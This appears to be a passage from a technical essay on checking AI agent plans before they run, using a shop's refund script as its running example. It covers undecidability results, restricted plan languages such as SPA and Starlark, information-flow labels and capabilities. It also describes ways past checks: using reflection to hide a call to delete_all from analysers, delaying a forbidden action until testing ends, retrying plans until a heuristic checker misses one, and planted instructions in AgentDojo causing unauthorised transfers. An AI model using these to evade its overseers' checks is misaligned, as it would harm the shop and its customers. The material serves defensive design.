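A graph can have a sound structure and still connect the wrong steps. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that advanced models now seldom make structural mistakes, so it also checks what each step needs and provides. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold when it ends. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then verifies that earlier steps establish everything later steps need.

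In the refund plan, `refund_all` could require that no charge exceeds 200 euros, and `check_amount` could guarantee it. If a planner connected `find_duplicates` directly to `refund_all`, the proof would fail. But the proof assumes that each step delivers what it guarantees, so the plan would still pass if `check_amount` compared cents with euros.

Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows and their conditions. For a task of answering questions about AI papers, 21 of the 40 workflows failed the check, but only 8 failed when the researchers removed the conditions that apply to the whole workflow. One workflow, for example, was supposed to have the model judge each possible answer independently, but it let the model see its earlier verdicts.

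Workflows that passed also performed better. On each of two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues ran three workflows that passed and three that failed, using five models. On 50 hard programming problems, the passing workflows solved 58 percent and the failing ones 43 percent. On 100 questions about AI papers, the scores were 37 and 28 percent. With only three workflows in each group, part of the gap could come from which ones they happened to pick. The scores also measure task success, not safety. A model wrote the conditions, so a person would still need to check that they match the shop's rules.

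### What a graph leaves out

The checks described above don't cover the code inside a node, so they all still pass if `find_duplicates` mistakes instalments for duplicates. Someone has to review that code as they would a script. If the node is itself an agent, it has no fixed code to review.

**Loops and conditions.** The planner doesn't know how many refunds there will be, so it can't draw one node for each. A single node can process the whole list, but this hides the loop and its limit of 500 inside a tool. For conditions, Kim and colleagues note that a planner can lay out a simple choice between two branches in advance, but may need to make a new plan when the choice is more complex. Agentproof treats every branch in the graph as one the agent could take, so it doesn't miss a forbidden route in the graph, but it may flag one that the conditions rule out. Xavier and colleagues did not measure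 how often these false alarms occur.

**Undeclared dependencies.** The message "we have refunded 39 euros" should go out only after the refund, but `email_all` takes its list from `check_amount` and doesn't use any result from `refund_all`. A planner that draws edges only where one step passes a value to another would leave out the edge from `refund_all` to `email_all`. In *GAP* (2025), a planning method built for speed, a missing edge means two steps are independent and can run at the same time. Customers might then be told about refunds that later fail.

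*ParaAgent* (2026) addresses this by having a language model compare pairs of tools. The model checks whether one tool needs a value from the other, or needs the other to make a change before it can run. But the model receives only each tool's name, description and required arguments, which may not mention every change the tool makes.

Wei expects a step with a missing dependency to receive incomplete input and fail a check while the plan is running. That wouldn't help here, because `email_all` has all the input it needs. A better solution is to have `refund_all` return receipts and make `email_all` require them. The emails then have to wait for the refunds, customers whose refunds failed don't get an email, and the check for missing inputs covers the dependency.

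Shared files and databases are harder. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), which looks for security flaws in agents, considers cases where one tool stores data that a later tool reads. If the refund plan also exported November's accounts, the totals could depend on how many refunds had gone through by then, even if the graph had no edge between the refunds and the export. The shop could list the data that each tool reads and writes. As long as the lists were complete, the checker could then require an order for any two steps that use the same data if at least one of them changes it.

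During execution, LLMCompiler can send results back to the planner and get a new graph, which nobody has reviewed. Wei proposes freezing each version of a plan, so that any change to its structure creates a new version. A reviewer could then approve a specific version, and the checks could run again on the next one. Wei has not built or tested this design.

A new version also has to account for what has already happened. In Lu and colleagues' dataset, the correct response to a failed call is a new graph with only the unfinished tasks. But if `refund_all` times out, the refunds may have gone out without a confirmation, and running the task again could pay customers twice. Wei therefore suggests stricter retry limits for steps that change something than for steps that only read. A survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, still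 lists recovery that respects dependencies as an open problem.

A plan can also become outdated without changing. In an example from the survey, a saved plan sends a notice to a company that no longer runs the facility. The refund plan could go wrong in a similar way if an employee refunded one of the charges by hand while the list was waiting for approval. The graph would still pass every check, and the customer would get the money twice unless the payment service rejected the second refund.

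## Knowing what no program checker can decide

The structural checks on a task graph always finish with an answer because a graph has a fixed number of steps and edges. A script is harder to check because its loops can run any number of times, and whether it reaches a particular line can depend on everything it has computed before. No checker can tell for every program whether a forbidden action will happen.

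### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever, such as one that loops until a number exceeds 10 but never increases it. The *halting problem* is to tell, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will stop. There is no program `halts(program, data)` that always finishes and returns `True` if `program` stops when run on `data`, and `False` if it doesn't.

To see why, suppose somebody had written `halts`. A programmer could then write this function:

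```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:  # run forever
            pass
```

Given the text of a program, `contrary` uses `halts` to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If `halts` predicts that it would, `contrary` runs forever; otherwise, `contrary` stops. When run on its own text, `contrary` therefore does the opposite of what `halts` predicts. The prediction is wrong either way, so `halts` cannot exist.

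The argument goes back to Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936), which studied machines that print digits. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every other machine, whether it will print digits forever. He proved that the same is true of whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. A reviewer of agent plans faces much the same question when checking whether a program will ever take a forbidden action.

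### Why no checker can catch exactly the scripts that call `delete_all`

Suppose the shop's system also has a function `delete_all`, which erases every customer record. A vendor offers a checker, `calls_delete_all(script)`, that always finishes and is always right about whether a script would ever call this function. The shop could use it to build `halts`:

```python
def halts(program, data):
    script = f"simulate({program!r}, {data!r})\ndelete_all()"
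    return calls_delete_all(script)
```

The script's first line runs `program` on `data` in a simulation that has no access to the shop's tools, and its second line calls `delete_all`. The second line runs only if the simulation finishes, so the script calls `delete_all` exactly when `program` stops. `halts` passes the script's text to the checker without running it, so nothing gets deleted. The checker's answer would therefore solve the halting problem. Since `halts` cannot exist, neither can the checker.

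Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the same construction, with a procedure that harms humans in place of `delete_all`.

Even a short, readable script can be this hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a script that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number, so the script is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true. A test run of a million steps found nothing wrong, but this proves little because nobody knows of an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. The same kind of test took 1,001 steps to catch a script based on the false claim that every square is below one million.

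Watching a script run can thus prove that it breaks a "never" rule, but while the script is still running, watching alone can't prove that it never will. Rules such as "every customer eventually gets an answer" are harder to check. Pérez-Acle shows that no general method can confirm every script that keeps such a rule, and none can confirm every script that breaks it. A customer who is still waiting might get an answer in the next minute, and an answer to one customer doesn't show that the next will get one.

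### Rice's theorem

The difficulty extends beyond deleting records. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved that if a question about what programs compute has different answers for different programs, no general method can answer it correctly for every program.

Rice's theorem applies to any set C of programs that depends only on their behaviour, so if two programs stop on the same inputs and return the same results, C contains both or neither. No checker can always finish and correctly tell whether a program is in C unless C is empty or contains every program.

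The proof works like the one for `delete_all`. Suppose a program that runs forever on every input is outside C. (If it is inside, the same argument works for the programs outside C.) Unless C is empty, it contains some program q. We can then build a new program that simulates `program` on `data` and then does whatever q does. If the simulation stops, the new program behaves like q and is in C. If it doesn't, the new program runs forever on every input and is outside C. A checker for C would therefore solve the halting problem, as before.

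Rice's theorem covers the results that programs return, whereas a refund is an effect. Pérez-Acle proves a similar theorem for rules about a program's visible actions. Neither theorem covers rules about a program's text. A checker can always tell whether a script contains the word `eval` or has more than 50 lines.

### Choosing which mistakes to accept

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) calls a guardrail *sound* if it blocks every dangerous program and *complete* if it blocks only dangerous ones. Rice's theorem implies that no guardrail can be both for every program. A team can accept false alarms, accept misses, or limit what scripts can do.

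**Accepting false alarms.** A sound checker blocks every script it cannot prove harmless. It might block a script that calls `delete_all` only if a charge is negative, even though the shop never has negative charges. False alarms are easy to notice because somebody complains when a harmless plan doesn't run. Improving the checker can reduce them but never remove them all. For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a harmless script that it cannot pass. This script searches for evidence that the checker would accept as proof that the script is harmless, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound checker accepts no such evidence, so the script searches forever and does no harm.

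**Accepting misses.** A complete checker flags only scripts that break the rule, so it has to let some harmful ones through. Dry execution is close to complete, because the script made every call in the log, but it can miss calls that only other data would trigger. When a harmful script is missed, the plan runs and nothing looks wrong until someone finds the damage. A reviewer can measure misses in advance by adding known harmful scripts to the plans and counting how many pass.

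Many checkers, including language models asked to judge a script, are heuristic and make both kinds of mistake. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,328 C programs from a competition for verification tools. The scoring deducted 32 points for a wrong "stops" and 16 for a wrong "runs forever", with no penalty for "unknown". GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, would have come second and third. For these scores, the researchers took ten answers per program and treated any disagreement as "unknown". This raised the score of a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, from 225 to 2,895.

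However, when GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run forever, it gave a valid proof only 41 percent of the time. Today's models are stronger, but a reviewer still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one without evidence to check. If the shop accepts only verdicts with a proof that a simple program can verify, a model's mistakes waste the shop's time but don't let a harmful script through.

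**Limiting the language or the running time.** In some restricted languages every program stops, which makes many more questions decidable. If a script has a time limit, a checker can find out what it does on a given input by running it in a sandbox until it stops or reaches the limit. A checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the limit allows, because a script could run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Franco and Gershenson find that bounding an agent's memory and running time makes its safety decidable but intractable, since all known methods can take exponentially long.

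Such limits also prevent agents from expressing or finishing some harmless plans. Reviewers notice this when an agent fails to write an acceptable script or the log shows a timeout. They should then look for half-finished work, because a time limit could stop the refund script after it has refunded a customer but before it has sent the email.

### What false alarms do to reviewers

Suppose agents submit 1,000 harmless plans and 10 harmful ones. A sound checker flags all 10 harmful plans. If it also flags 15 percent of the harmless ones, it raises 150 false alarms, and only about 6 percent of its 160 flags are correct.

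The checker is still useful because people no longer have to check the other 850 plans against this rule, and the share of harmful plans among those they review rises from 1 to 6 percent. But they see 15 false alarms for every real problem. A reviewer who approved every flagged plan without reading it would be right 94 percent of the time, and would soon learn from experience that flags rarely matter.

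Carefully reviewing 160 flags would take almost 29 hours at 10.8 minutes each, the average time Dissanayake and colleagues' participants took when they fixed a silent defect. If reviewers also recognised only half of the ten harmful plans, as Kaufman and Murali's programmers did with incorrect assertions, they would overrule the checker on the other five and let them run. Even a sound checker therefore can't guarantee that harmful plans are stopped if people can overrule it.

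The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful plans are. With one harmful plan among 1,000 harmless ones, the same checker would raise 151 flags, one of them correct. With ten harmful plans and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would raise 20 flags, half of them correct. A team should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own agents' plans before asking people to handle the flags.

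### Rejecting what cannot be proved

The halting theorem rules out a single method that can tell whether any given program will stop, but a particular script can be easy to verify. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* describes the stronger conclusion, that nobody can tell whether a program will stop without running it, as a common misreading. Rice expected "special methods for particular functions", and Turing noted in a footnote that one can often settle the question for whole classes of cases. The refund script is an easy case. Both of its loops go through finite lists, so it stops as long as every tool call returns, and nothing in its text calls `delete_all`.

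Scripts that are hard to check also seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, and about 1.6 percent of them performed a forbidden action. Watching the first 128 steps caught all of these. However, agents don't write random programs, and an attacker could write a script that delays its forbidden action until after any test has ended.

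A reviewer doesn't have to classify every possible script, and may reject any it cannot prove harmless. So the impossibility of perfect verification doesn't justify an agent submitting a script nobody can verify. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, admits eBPF programs, which extend it, only if its verifier can prove them safe. In Pérez-Acle's terms, a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every plan it must allow and none that it must refuse, and it doesn't matter which other plans are on the list. The shop might have to allow scripts that go through a list of charges and call its three tools within the limits, but it doesn't need to allow a refund script that depends on Goldbach's conjecture.

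This policy also spares reviewers from reading the 160 flagged plans, which go back to the agent so it can try again with a simpler script. Retrying is safe with a sound checker, because any version that passes satisfies the rule. With a heuristic checker, the agent may eventually produce a harmful version that the checker misses.

As a result, some useful plans never pass, especially if the check is crude. Pérez-Acle tried a rule that rejects any program containing the forbidden action, even in a part that never runs. The rule passed 72 percent of the harmless programs among all possible toy programs with three internal states, but only 47 percent among those with five. More sophisticated methods also have drawbacks. Dantas and colleagues found no approach to checking agents' plans that is sound and complete, handles large plans, captures what the rules mean and still leaves the agent useful.

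### Code that analysers cannot see

In practice, ordinary language features defeat analysers long before the theorems do. These two lines of Python call `delete_all`, although its name never appears in them:

```python
name = "delete" + "_" + "all"
globals()[name]()
```

The script builds the name while it runs and then looks up the function with that name. This is a form of *reflection*, in which a program inspects or changes its own parts. Python's `eval` and `exec` go further and run any text as code. A script can also download code that the reviewer never sees.

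Such features leave gaps in *call graphs*, which are maps of which function calls which. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) cites an average recall of about 70 percent for PyCG, a Python tool, so it missed about three in ten of the calls people had found by hand. If one of the missing calls leads to `delete_all`, the analyser will wrongly report that the script can't reach that function. Another study compared call graphs for 31 Java programs with actual runs and found a median recall of 88 percent. Reflection can leave a Java call graph empty. Analysers sometimes leave out a whole JavaScript module when the code computes the module's name while running. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) cites a comparison in which 62 of 92 Android apps made calls that were missing from their static call graphs.

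Newer tools have the same limits. The Python analyser in *CPyGraph* (2026) reached 100 percent recall on one benchmark, but reflection, code generated at run time, extensions written in other languages and external services can add behaviour that it doesn't model.

These studies looked at whole programs and apps. A 20-line plan rarely needs such features, so the shop can forbid them. It is safer to list the constructs and functions a script may use and reject everything else than to list forbidden names, because Python offers many ways to reach the same function. Franco and Gershenson also prove that no finite blacklist can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one.

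Even a list of approved tools fails if one of them can run arbitrary code. If the shop allowed a tool called `run_python`, a script could pass it a harmful program as text, and every call in the script would still be on the list.

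## Choosing a restricted language for the plan

Rejecting every plan it can't prove harmless is practical for a shop only if most useful plans are easy to prove harmless. A *restricted language* helps by leaving out features, such as unbounded loops. Each missing feature makes some plans impossible to write but lets a checker determine more about the rest.

### From a flat list to a full language

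The table starts with the smallest language and adds one feature in each row. It assumes that every tool call returns.

| The language allows | Example | What a checker can always work out |
|---|---|---|
| A flat list of tool calls | Refund charge `ch_1042` | Which calls the plan makes, and in what order |
| Branches | Refund the charge only if it is 200 euros or less | That the plan ends, and that each call runs at most once |
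| Loops over finite lists | Refund each charge on a list | That the plan ends, and the most calls it can make for lists of a given length |
| Recursion on ever smaller parts | Add up the invoices in a folder and in all the folders inside it | That the plan ends |
| Unlimited loops and recursion | Ask the bank again until it confirms | Facts about the plan's text, but not whether the plan ends |

In the last row, Rice's theorem rules out a general method for nearly every question about behaviour. But even without loops, a checker can't always tell whether some data could lead a plan to a forbidden call. Suppose a plan calls `delete_all` if three whole numbers in its input satisfy x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. Testing small numbers finds no solution, but mathematicians found one with 17-digit numbers in 2019. No method can tell, for every equation built from sums and products, whether it has a whole-number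 solution. If a plan without loops can only compare values, a solver can always tell whether it could reach a forbidden call. Leaving arithmetic out of the language can therefore help a checker as much as leaving out `while`.

### Why the refund script ends

The refund script has no `while` and defines no functions, so it ends if its two `for` loops end. The second loop makes at most 500 passes and at most one refund per pass, and no other line calls `refund`, so one run makes at most 500 refunds. Two runs could make 1,000, so the shop also has to control how often the script runs.

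The first loop goes through `charges` itself, and here Python needs an extra rule, because a program can lengthen a list while looping over it:

```python
for charge in charges:
    charges.append(charge)
```

This loop never reaches the end of the list, so it runs until the computer runs out of memory. The refund script does not have this problem because its first loop adds items only to `duplicates`. A checker has to confirm that, or the language has to forbid changing a list while looping over it.

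Even a plan that is guaranteed to finish may take too long. If a plan nests four loops, each over 10,000 charges, the innermost line runs 10¹⁶ times, which takes about 317 years at a million passes per second. A restricted language therefore still needs a limit on steps or running time.

### Total languages and Starlark

In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, the computer scientist David Turner (1995) proposed a language in which every program ends with a result. He later called this approach total functional programming. The proposal has three rules. Every built-in operation must return a result for every input, so 0 / 0 gives 0. A function may call itself only on a part of its input, such as the rest of a list. The third, more technical rule restricts data types that would otherwise allow endless recursion.

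Turner estimated that about 80 percent of the algorithms people ordinarily write already obey the rule on recursion. Quicksort, a common sorting method, breaks the rule, but a version that builds a tree obeys it and makes exactly the same comparisons. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor was harder to express naturally. To handle services that run all day, Turner distinguishes finite data from endless streams and requires only that a stream produce each item after a finite amount of work.

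These rules guarantee a result, but not a quick or sensible one. They allow Ackermann's function, which returns a number with 19,729 digits for the inputs 4 and 2. A script that mistakenly divides zero by zero continues with 0 as the result, but a plan that moves money should stop at such an error.

Starlark is a more familiar compromise. It looks like Python, and build tools such as Google's Bazel and Meta's Buck2 use it to describe how to build software. According to Bazel's *Starlark Language*, it forbids recursion and gives dictionaries a fixed order, so the same input produces the same sequence of steps. *Skylark in Go*, a specification under the language's earlier name, reserves the word `while` but doesn't use it. Starlark also forbids changing a list while looping over it.

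Bazel restricts its BUILD files further. They can't define functions, and loops may appear only inside expressions that build a list. Developers put more complicated logic in separate files. A shop could divide the work the same way, with agents writing short plans and staff writing and reviewing the functions those plans call.

### The record of the eBPF verifier

eBPF programs run inside the Linux kernel, where one mistake can expose the whole computer. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes how the verifier follows the possible paths through a program and simulates each instruction, tracking the range of possible values at each step. After a test for "greater than 8", for example, the value is at least 9 on one branch and at most 8 on the other. A program may call only the functions that the kernel allows for that type of program.

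At first, eBPF had no loops, so compilers copied out a loop's body once for each pass. *bpf* (Starovoitov, 2019) added loops by having the verifier simulate every pass. The verifier rejects a program after simulating a million instructions (qmonnet, 2023, *Did you know? eBPF program size limit*), and programs from unprivileged users may have at most 4,096 instructions. The simulation limit keeps out loops that would take centuries to run, but it also rejects some harmless programs.

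The verifier raises false alarms for other reasons too. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records into an 800-byte space. If the first record takes 300 bytes, the second may take at most 500, so they always fit. But the verifier tracks the second record's start and length separately, with each ranging from 0 to 800, so it allows for a total of 1,600 and rejects the program.

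Researchers have built add-ons that let a programmer supply a proof in such cases, so the kernel can accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject. But the kernel then depends on the code that checks the proofs. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in one such checker and showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs past it. Their replacement has a computer-checked proof of correctness and ran 1.3 times faster.

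The verifier itself has had many bugs. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025, identified mostly from developers' fixes, and 520 of them were in the verifier. One, from 2022, involved functions that return either a memory address or zero. The verifier should forbid arithmetic on the result until the program has tested which it is. It had a list of the kinds of value this rule covered, but when Linux gained a new kind, nobody added it. An attacker could add 1 to a copy of a zero while the verifier still treated the copy as zero, which could let the attacker read and change kernel memory. A list of the kinds on which arithmetic was allowed would have been safer, because the verifier would have rejected arithmetic on the new kind until somebody added it.

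About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were in the code that supports programs while they run, including the functions they call. The shop has the same exposure, since restricting the agent's language does not fix a bug in `refund`. A program can also obey every rule the verifier checks and still do harm. *Heimdall* (2026) reports nine bugs in real programs that the verifier had accepted. One bug exposed about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory for each filename the program recorded.

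Good error messages also matter, especially if an agent has to correct its own plans. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) points out that the verifier's final message shows where verification stopped, which can be far from the mistake.

### SPA, a language for agent plans

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, designed a small language specifically for agents. A plan is a list of steps in JSON, the format that Erik Meijer also uses for agent workflows. There are six kinds of step:

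- `tool` calls a tool, and is the only step that can have an effect on outside systems.
- `q-llm` gives text to a *quarantined* language model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.
- `retrieve` loads a result saved during an earlier request.
- `display` shows something to the user.
- `condition` chooses between two branches.
- `loop` runs some steps once for each item in a list.

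Conditions can only compare values or test whether one exists or is in a list. There is no arithmetic, and a plan can't define functions or assemble text from pieces. The main part of the refund plan might look like this, without the email and the notes on purpose that each tool step must carry:

```json
{"type": "loop",
 "collection": {"attr": {"var": "found", "path": ["duplicates"]}},
 "item_var": "charge",
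 "body": [
   {"type": "condition",
    "predicate": {"op": "lte",
                  "left": {"attr": {"var": "charge", "path": ["amount"]}},
                  "right": 200},
    "true_branch": [
      {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "refund",
       "inputs": {"charge_id": {"attr": {"var": "charge", "path": ["id"]}},
                  "amount": {"attr": {"var": "charge", "path": ["amount"]}}},
       "output": "receipt"}],
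    "false_branch": []}]}
```

The language can't express the search for duplicates, because variables don't carry over from one pass of a loop to the next and the plan can't keep a record of the charges it has already checked. The plan could compare every charge with every other in nested loops, but if a customer paid three times, the third charge would match both earlier ones and the plan would refund it twice. The plan also can't cut a list off at 500 items. As with a task graph, the shop would have to hide the search and the cut-off inside a tool.

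SPA combines this language with *information-flow control*, which labels data and blocks flows that the labels forbid. Each value has one label for secrecy and another for trustworthiness. When a step combines several values, the result is as secret as the most secret of them and as trustworthy as the least trustworthy. Each tool has a maximum secrecy and a minimum trustworthiness for its inputs. Programming languages can also build such labels into their types.

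Conditions and loops pass on labels too. If an untrusted email determines whether a payment happens, the payment depends on untrusted data even if the amount and the recipient come from the user. SPA gives every step inside a branch or loop the labels of the condition or list that controls it. The quarantined model can't make data more trustworthy, so its summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

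Before any tool runs, a checker goes through the plan once, including both sides of every branch. If a tool call breaks the rules, SPA rejects the whole plan. If only a `display` step breaks them, SPA blacks out the forbidden item and shows the rest. An interpreter then runs an accepted plan exactly as written.

The planning model gets only one attempt per request. It never receives the results of its tool calls or the reasons for a rejection, because Girrens and Wang don't want it to keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes the checker. Retrying is safe if the checker and its labels are right, but if the shop has mislabelled a tool, repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe plan will pass. Allowing only one attempt also means that a misplaced bracket ends the request.

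### What the labels cost

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel and banking. For the attacks, it plants instructions in the data that tools return, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo starts afresh for each task, so they also split every task into two to five successive requests, so that an instruction planted during one request could do harm in a later one. In both versions, SPA saves results with their labels and shows the planning model only a description of them.

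| Test | Labels | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request per task | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request per task | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests per task | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests per task | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The 0.2 percent includes two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

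Most of the lost tasks needed an action that depended on outside data. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The account number comes from the invoice, which an attacker could have forged, so the label check blocks the payment even if the invoice is genuine. With one request per task, the check stopped about 53 percent of runs. The share of tasks completed fell by 35 percentage points in travel but only 6 in banking.

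A more capable planning model would probably complete few of these tasks, because the conflict lies in the tasks themselves. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling each field of a record separately, or treating a value as more trustworthy after an explicit check. For example, a tool could compare the account number on an invoice with the one the company has on file for that supplier.

The refund plan has the same difficulty. Charge records contain notes that customers wrote, so the shop might label everything from `list_charges` as untrusted. If `refund` requires trustworthy input, SPA would reject every plan that refunds a charge from the list. If the shop labels the records as trustworthy, SPA accepts the plan, but it also accepts a forged email address. With separate labels, the shop could trust the charge numbers and amounts from its payment service without trusting the notes.

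In this test, the labels prevented only four successful attacks in 949 runs and lowered the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points. Writing the plan before reading any data seems to have provided most of the protection, although Girrens and Wang didn't test an ordinary step-by-step agent for comparison. The four attacks were serious, however. Three made unauthorised transfers and one changed a password. In each, an attacker's text passed through the quarantined model and became input to a sensitive tool. The benchmark's attacks mostly plant instructions. An attacker who planted a false account number instead might succeed much more often against a system without labels.

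### Keeping part of Python

A team can also keep Python's syntax but allow only some of its features, as CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does. One model writes restricted Python from the user's request, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and applies a policy before every tool call.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) argues that CaMeL's restricted Python is hard to analyse because it inherits dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops, simple conditions and labels in its types.

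Reflection is the easiest feature to remove, because the shop can leave it off its list of permitted constructs, functions and attributes. The refund script needs little more than assignments, `for`, `if`, comparisons, list operations, formatted text and the three tools.

Dynamic typing is harder to deal with. Python doesn't fix in advance whether `amount` is a number or text, so if one charge has the text "39", comparing it with 200 raises an exception. Tools can also raise exceptions. If `send_email` fails for the fortieth customer, the script stops and the remaining customers get no refund. Exceptions can also leak information, because an error that occurs only for certain secret values reveals something about them. Tallam and Miller would have tools return an explicit success or error, which the script must handle.

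A new language doesn't automatically solve these problems. SPA checks the format of values during the run and stops if a tool fails, so it too could leave the refunds half finished.

### Whether models can write an unfamiliar language

Models are trained on a lot of Python but little or none of a language a team has just invented. SPA gives some evidence that this needn't be a serious obstacle. Its small planning model, GPT-5.4 nano, learned the language from a description and three worked examples in its instructions. With the labels off, about 81 percent of its plans reached execution. Many of these were still wrong or incomplete, since it completed only 53 percent of the tasks.

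The result may not carry over to other languages. SPA's plans are in JSON, which models handle well, and developers can force a model's output to fit a given JSON structure. A language with unusual punctuation or layout could cause more errors. Models can also make errors in familiar languages, as when the older models couldn't write line breaks in Python.

### Choosing a language, and noticing when it is too small

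A team can write plans for requests it has already handled, then look for the smallest language that covers most of them. A flat list is enough for a few known actions, and branches let the plan make simple choices. If the number of items depends on the data, as with refunds, the language needs loops over finite lists, with limits on the number of steps and on the calls to each tool. Few business plans need recursion. A plan that must wait for a bank's confirmation can call a waiting tool with a time limit instead of looping until it arrives.

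Unrestricted Python can still be useful for calculations that have no effects. The shop could let an agent search for duplicates in a sandbox without tools, then pass the resulting list to a restricted plan that makes the refunds. The limits of 500 refunds and 200 euros would hold even if the search was wrong, but someone would still have to review how the search defines a duplicate.

If several languages are suitable, the team should prefer one that its model writes reliably and its reviewers can already read. An existing language with a tested interpreter, such as Starlark, is usually safer than a new language, whose new checker will have bugs.

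A language is too small if its users keep adding *escape hatches*, or ways around its limits. In eBPF, even modest nested loops can exhaust the million-instruction limit (Zingerman, *bpf verifier scalar evolution progress*), so developers rewrite ordinary loops to use special constructs. One of these, the function `bpf_loop`, allows about eight million passes, according to *Loops and Iterators in eBPF* (ebpfchirp). *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs* (Alden, 2025) reports a proposal to add runtime checks so that the kernel could one day interrupt a running program.

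Some escape hatches are safe, such as `bpf_loop`, which guarantees that the loop ends and still lets the verifier check the code inside it. A tool such as `run_python` is much worse because it brings back everything the language left out. Even narrow tools hide decisions from the reviewer, as the duplicate search does in SPA. The shop should therefore track which tools people ask for. If they want a tool to filter charges by amount, then others to filter by date and country, it should add a filter step to the language so that the conditions appear in the plan.

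## Declaring what the program may do: effect types and capabilities

A restricted language sets the same limits for every plan, but different plans need different tools. The refund script has to read charges, make refunds and send emails. It doesn't need to write files, although a script that produces a monthly report might. A script can declare what it may do in its *signature*, the line that describes a function's inputs and result. A compiler, which checks and translates code before it runs, can then reject the script if it does anything the signature doesn't declare.

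### Effect types

An ordinary type describes the value that a piece of code returns, such as a number. An *effect type* also lists the effects the code may have. Lucassen (1987), in *Types and Effects*, a thesis that David Gifford supervised at MIT, proposed languages in which every expression has both. In a simplified notation, with the effects after the exclamation mark:

```
add_tax(price: number): number ! {}
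save_price(price: number): number ! {write prices}
```

The first function only computes a value, while the second may also change the stored prices. Any function that calls `save_price` has the same effect, so the label appears in the signature of every caller, up to that of the whole program.

Earlier compilers tried to work out effects from a call graph, which is unreliable when a program passes functions as values. Lucassen instead has programmers declare each function's effects, so the compiler only has to verify the declarations. The effects are part of the function's type, so they stay with the function wherever the program passes it. Like SPA's checker, the compiler counts the effects on both sides of every branch, so it can raise false alarms.

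Effect types are not widely used in industry. *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects* names only one example in a widely used industrial language, Java's checked exceptions, which make a function declare the errors it may raise. The paper attributes this limited adoption to the length of the declarations. Tate and Leijen (2010) shorten them with a few broad effects, such as `pure` and `io`, which the compiler can infer. But `io` would cover issuing a refund, sending an email and deleting a database, so the shop needs narrower labels.

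### Capabilities

A *capability* is an unforgeable value that a program must hold in order to use a resource. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who in 1966 were designing computers that several people could use at once. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to a resource, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it. The computation can't reach anything that isn't on its list.

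Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, applied the idea inside programs. In his object-capability model, capabilities are ordinary objects, and code can affect something only if it holds a reference to it. For example:

```python
def record(receipts: File, line: str):
    receipts.write(line)
```

This function writes to whichever file its caller passes in. In ordinary Python the signature guarantees little, because the function could also call `open` on any other file. A capability-safe language removes this kind of global access, so a function can use only the resources it has been given.

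*Objects as Secure Capabilities* (Duffy, 2015), which describes Microsoft's experimental operating system Midori, explains that programmers can make capabilities as broad or narrow as they like because capabilities are objects. The shop could put its refund service inside a new object that rejects any refund above 200 euros and any refund after the 500th. A script that holds only this object can't exceed those limits, even if the agent forgot to write them into the script. However, the object enforces the limits during the run, so a faulty script could still make 500 refunds before the 501st fails.

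### A signature for the refund script

Scala 3, a programming language from EPFL in Lausanne, combines the two ideas. Capabilities are ordinary values, and a function's type lists the ones it may use. This list is its *capture set*. Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*, give a short example of a task that may use only the network and fails to compile because it reads a file. The refund script can follow the same pattern:

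```scala
val plan: () ->{charges, refunds, mail} Unit = () =>
  val november = charges.list("2026-11-01", "2026-11-30")
  for charge <- findDuplicates(november).take(500) if charge.amount <= 200 do
    refunds.refund(charge.id, charge.amount)
    mail.send(charge.customerEmail, notice(charge))
```

In the signature on the first line, the empty brackets mean the plan takes no inputs, and `Unit` means it returns no result. The capture set between them shows that the plan may read charges, make refunds and send emails. The functions `findDuplicates` and `notice` only compute values, so they add nothing to the set.

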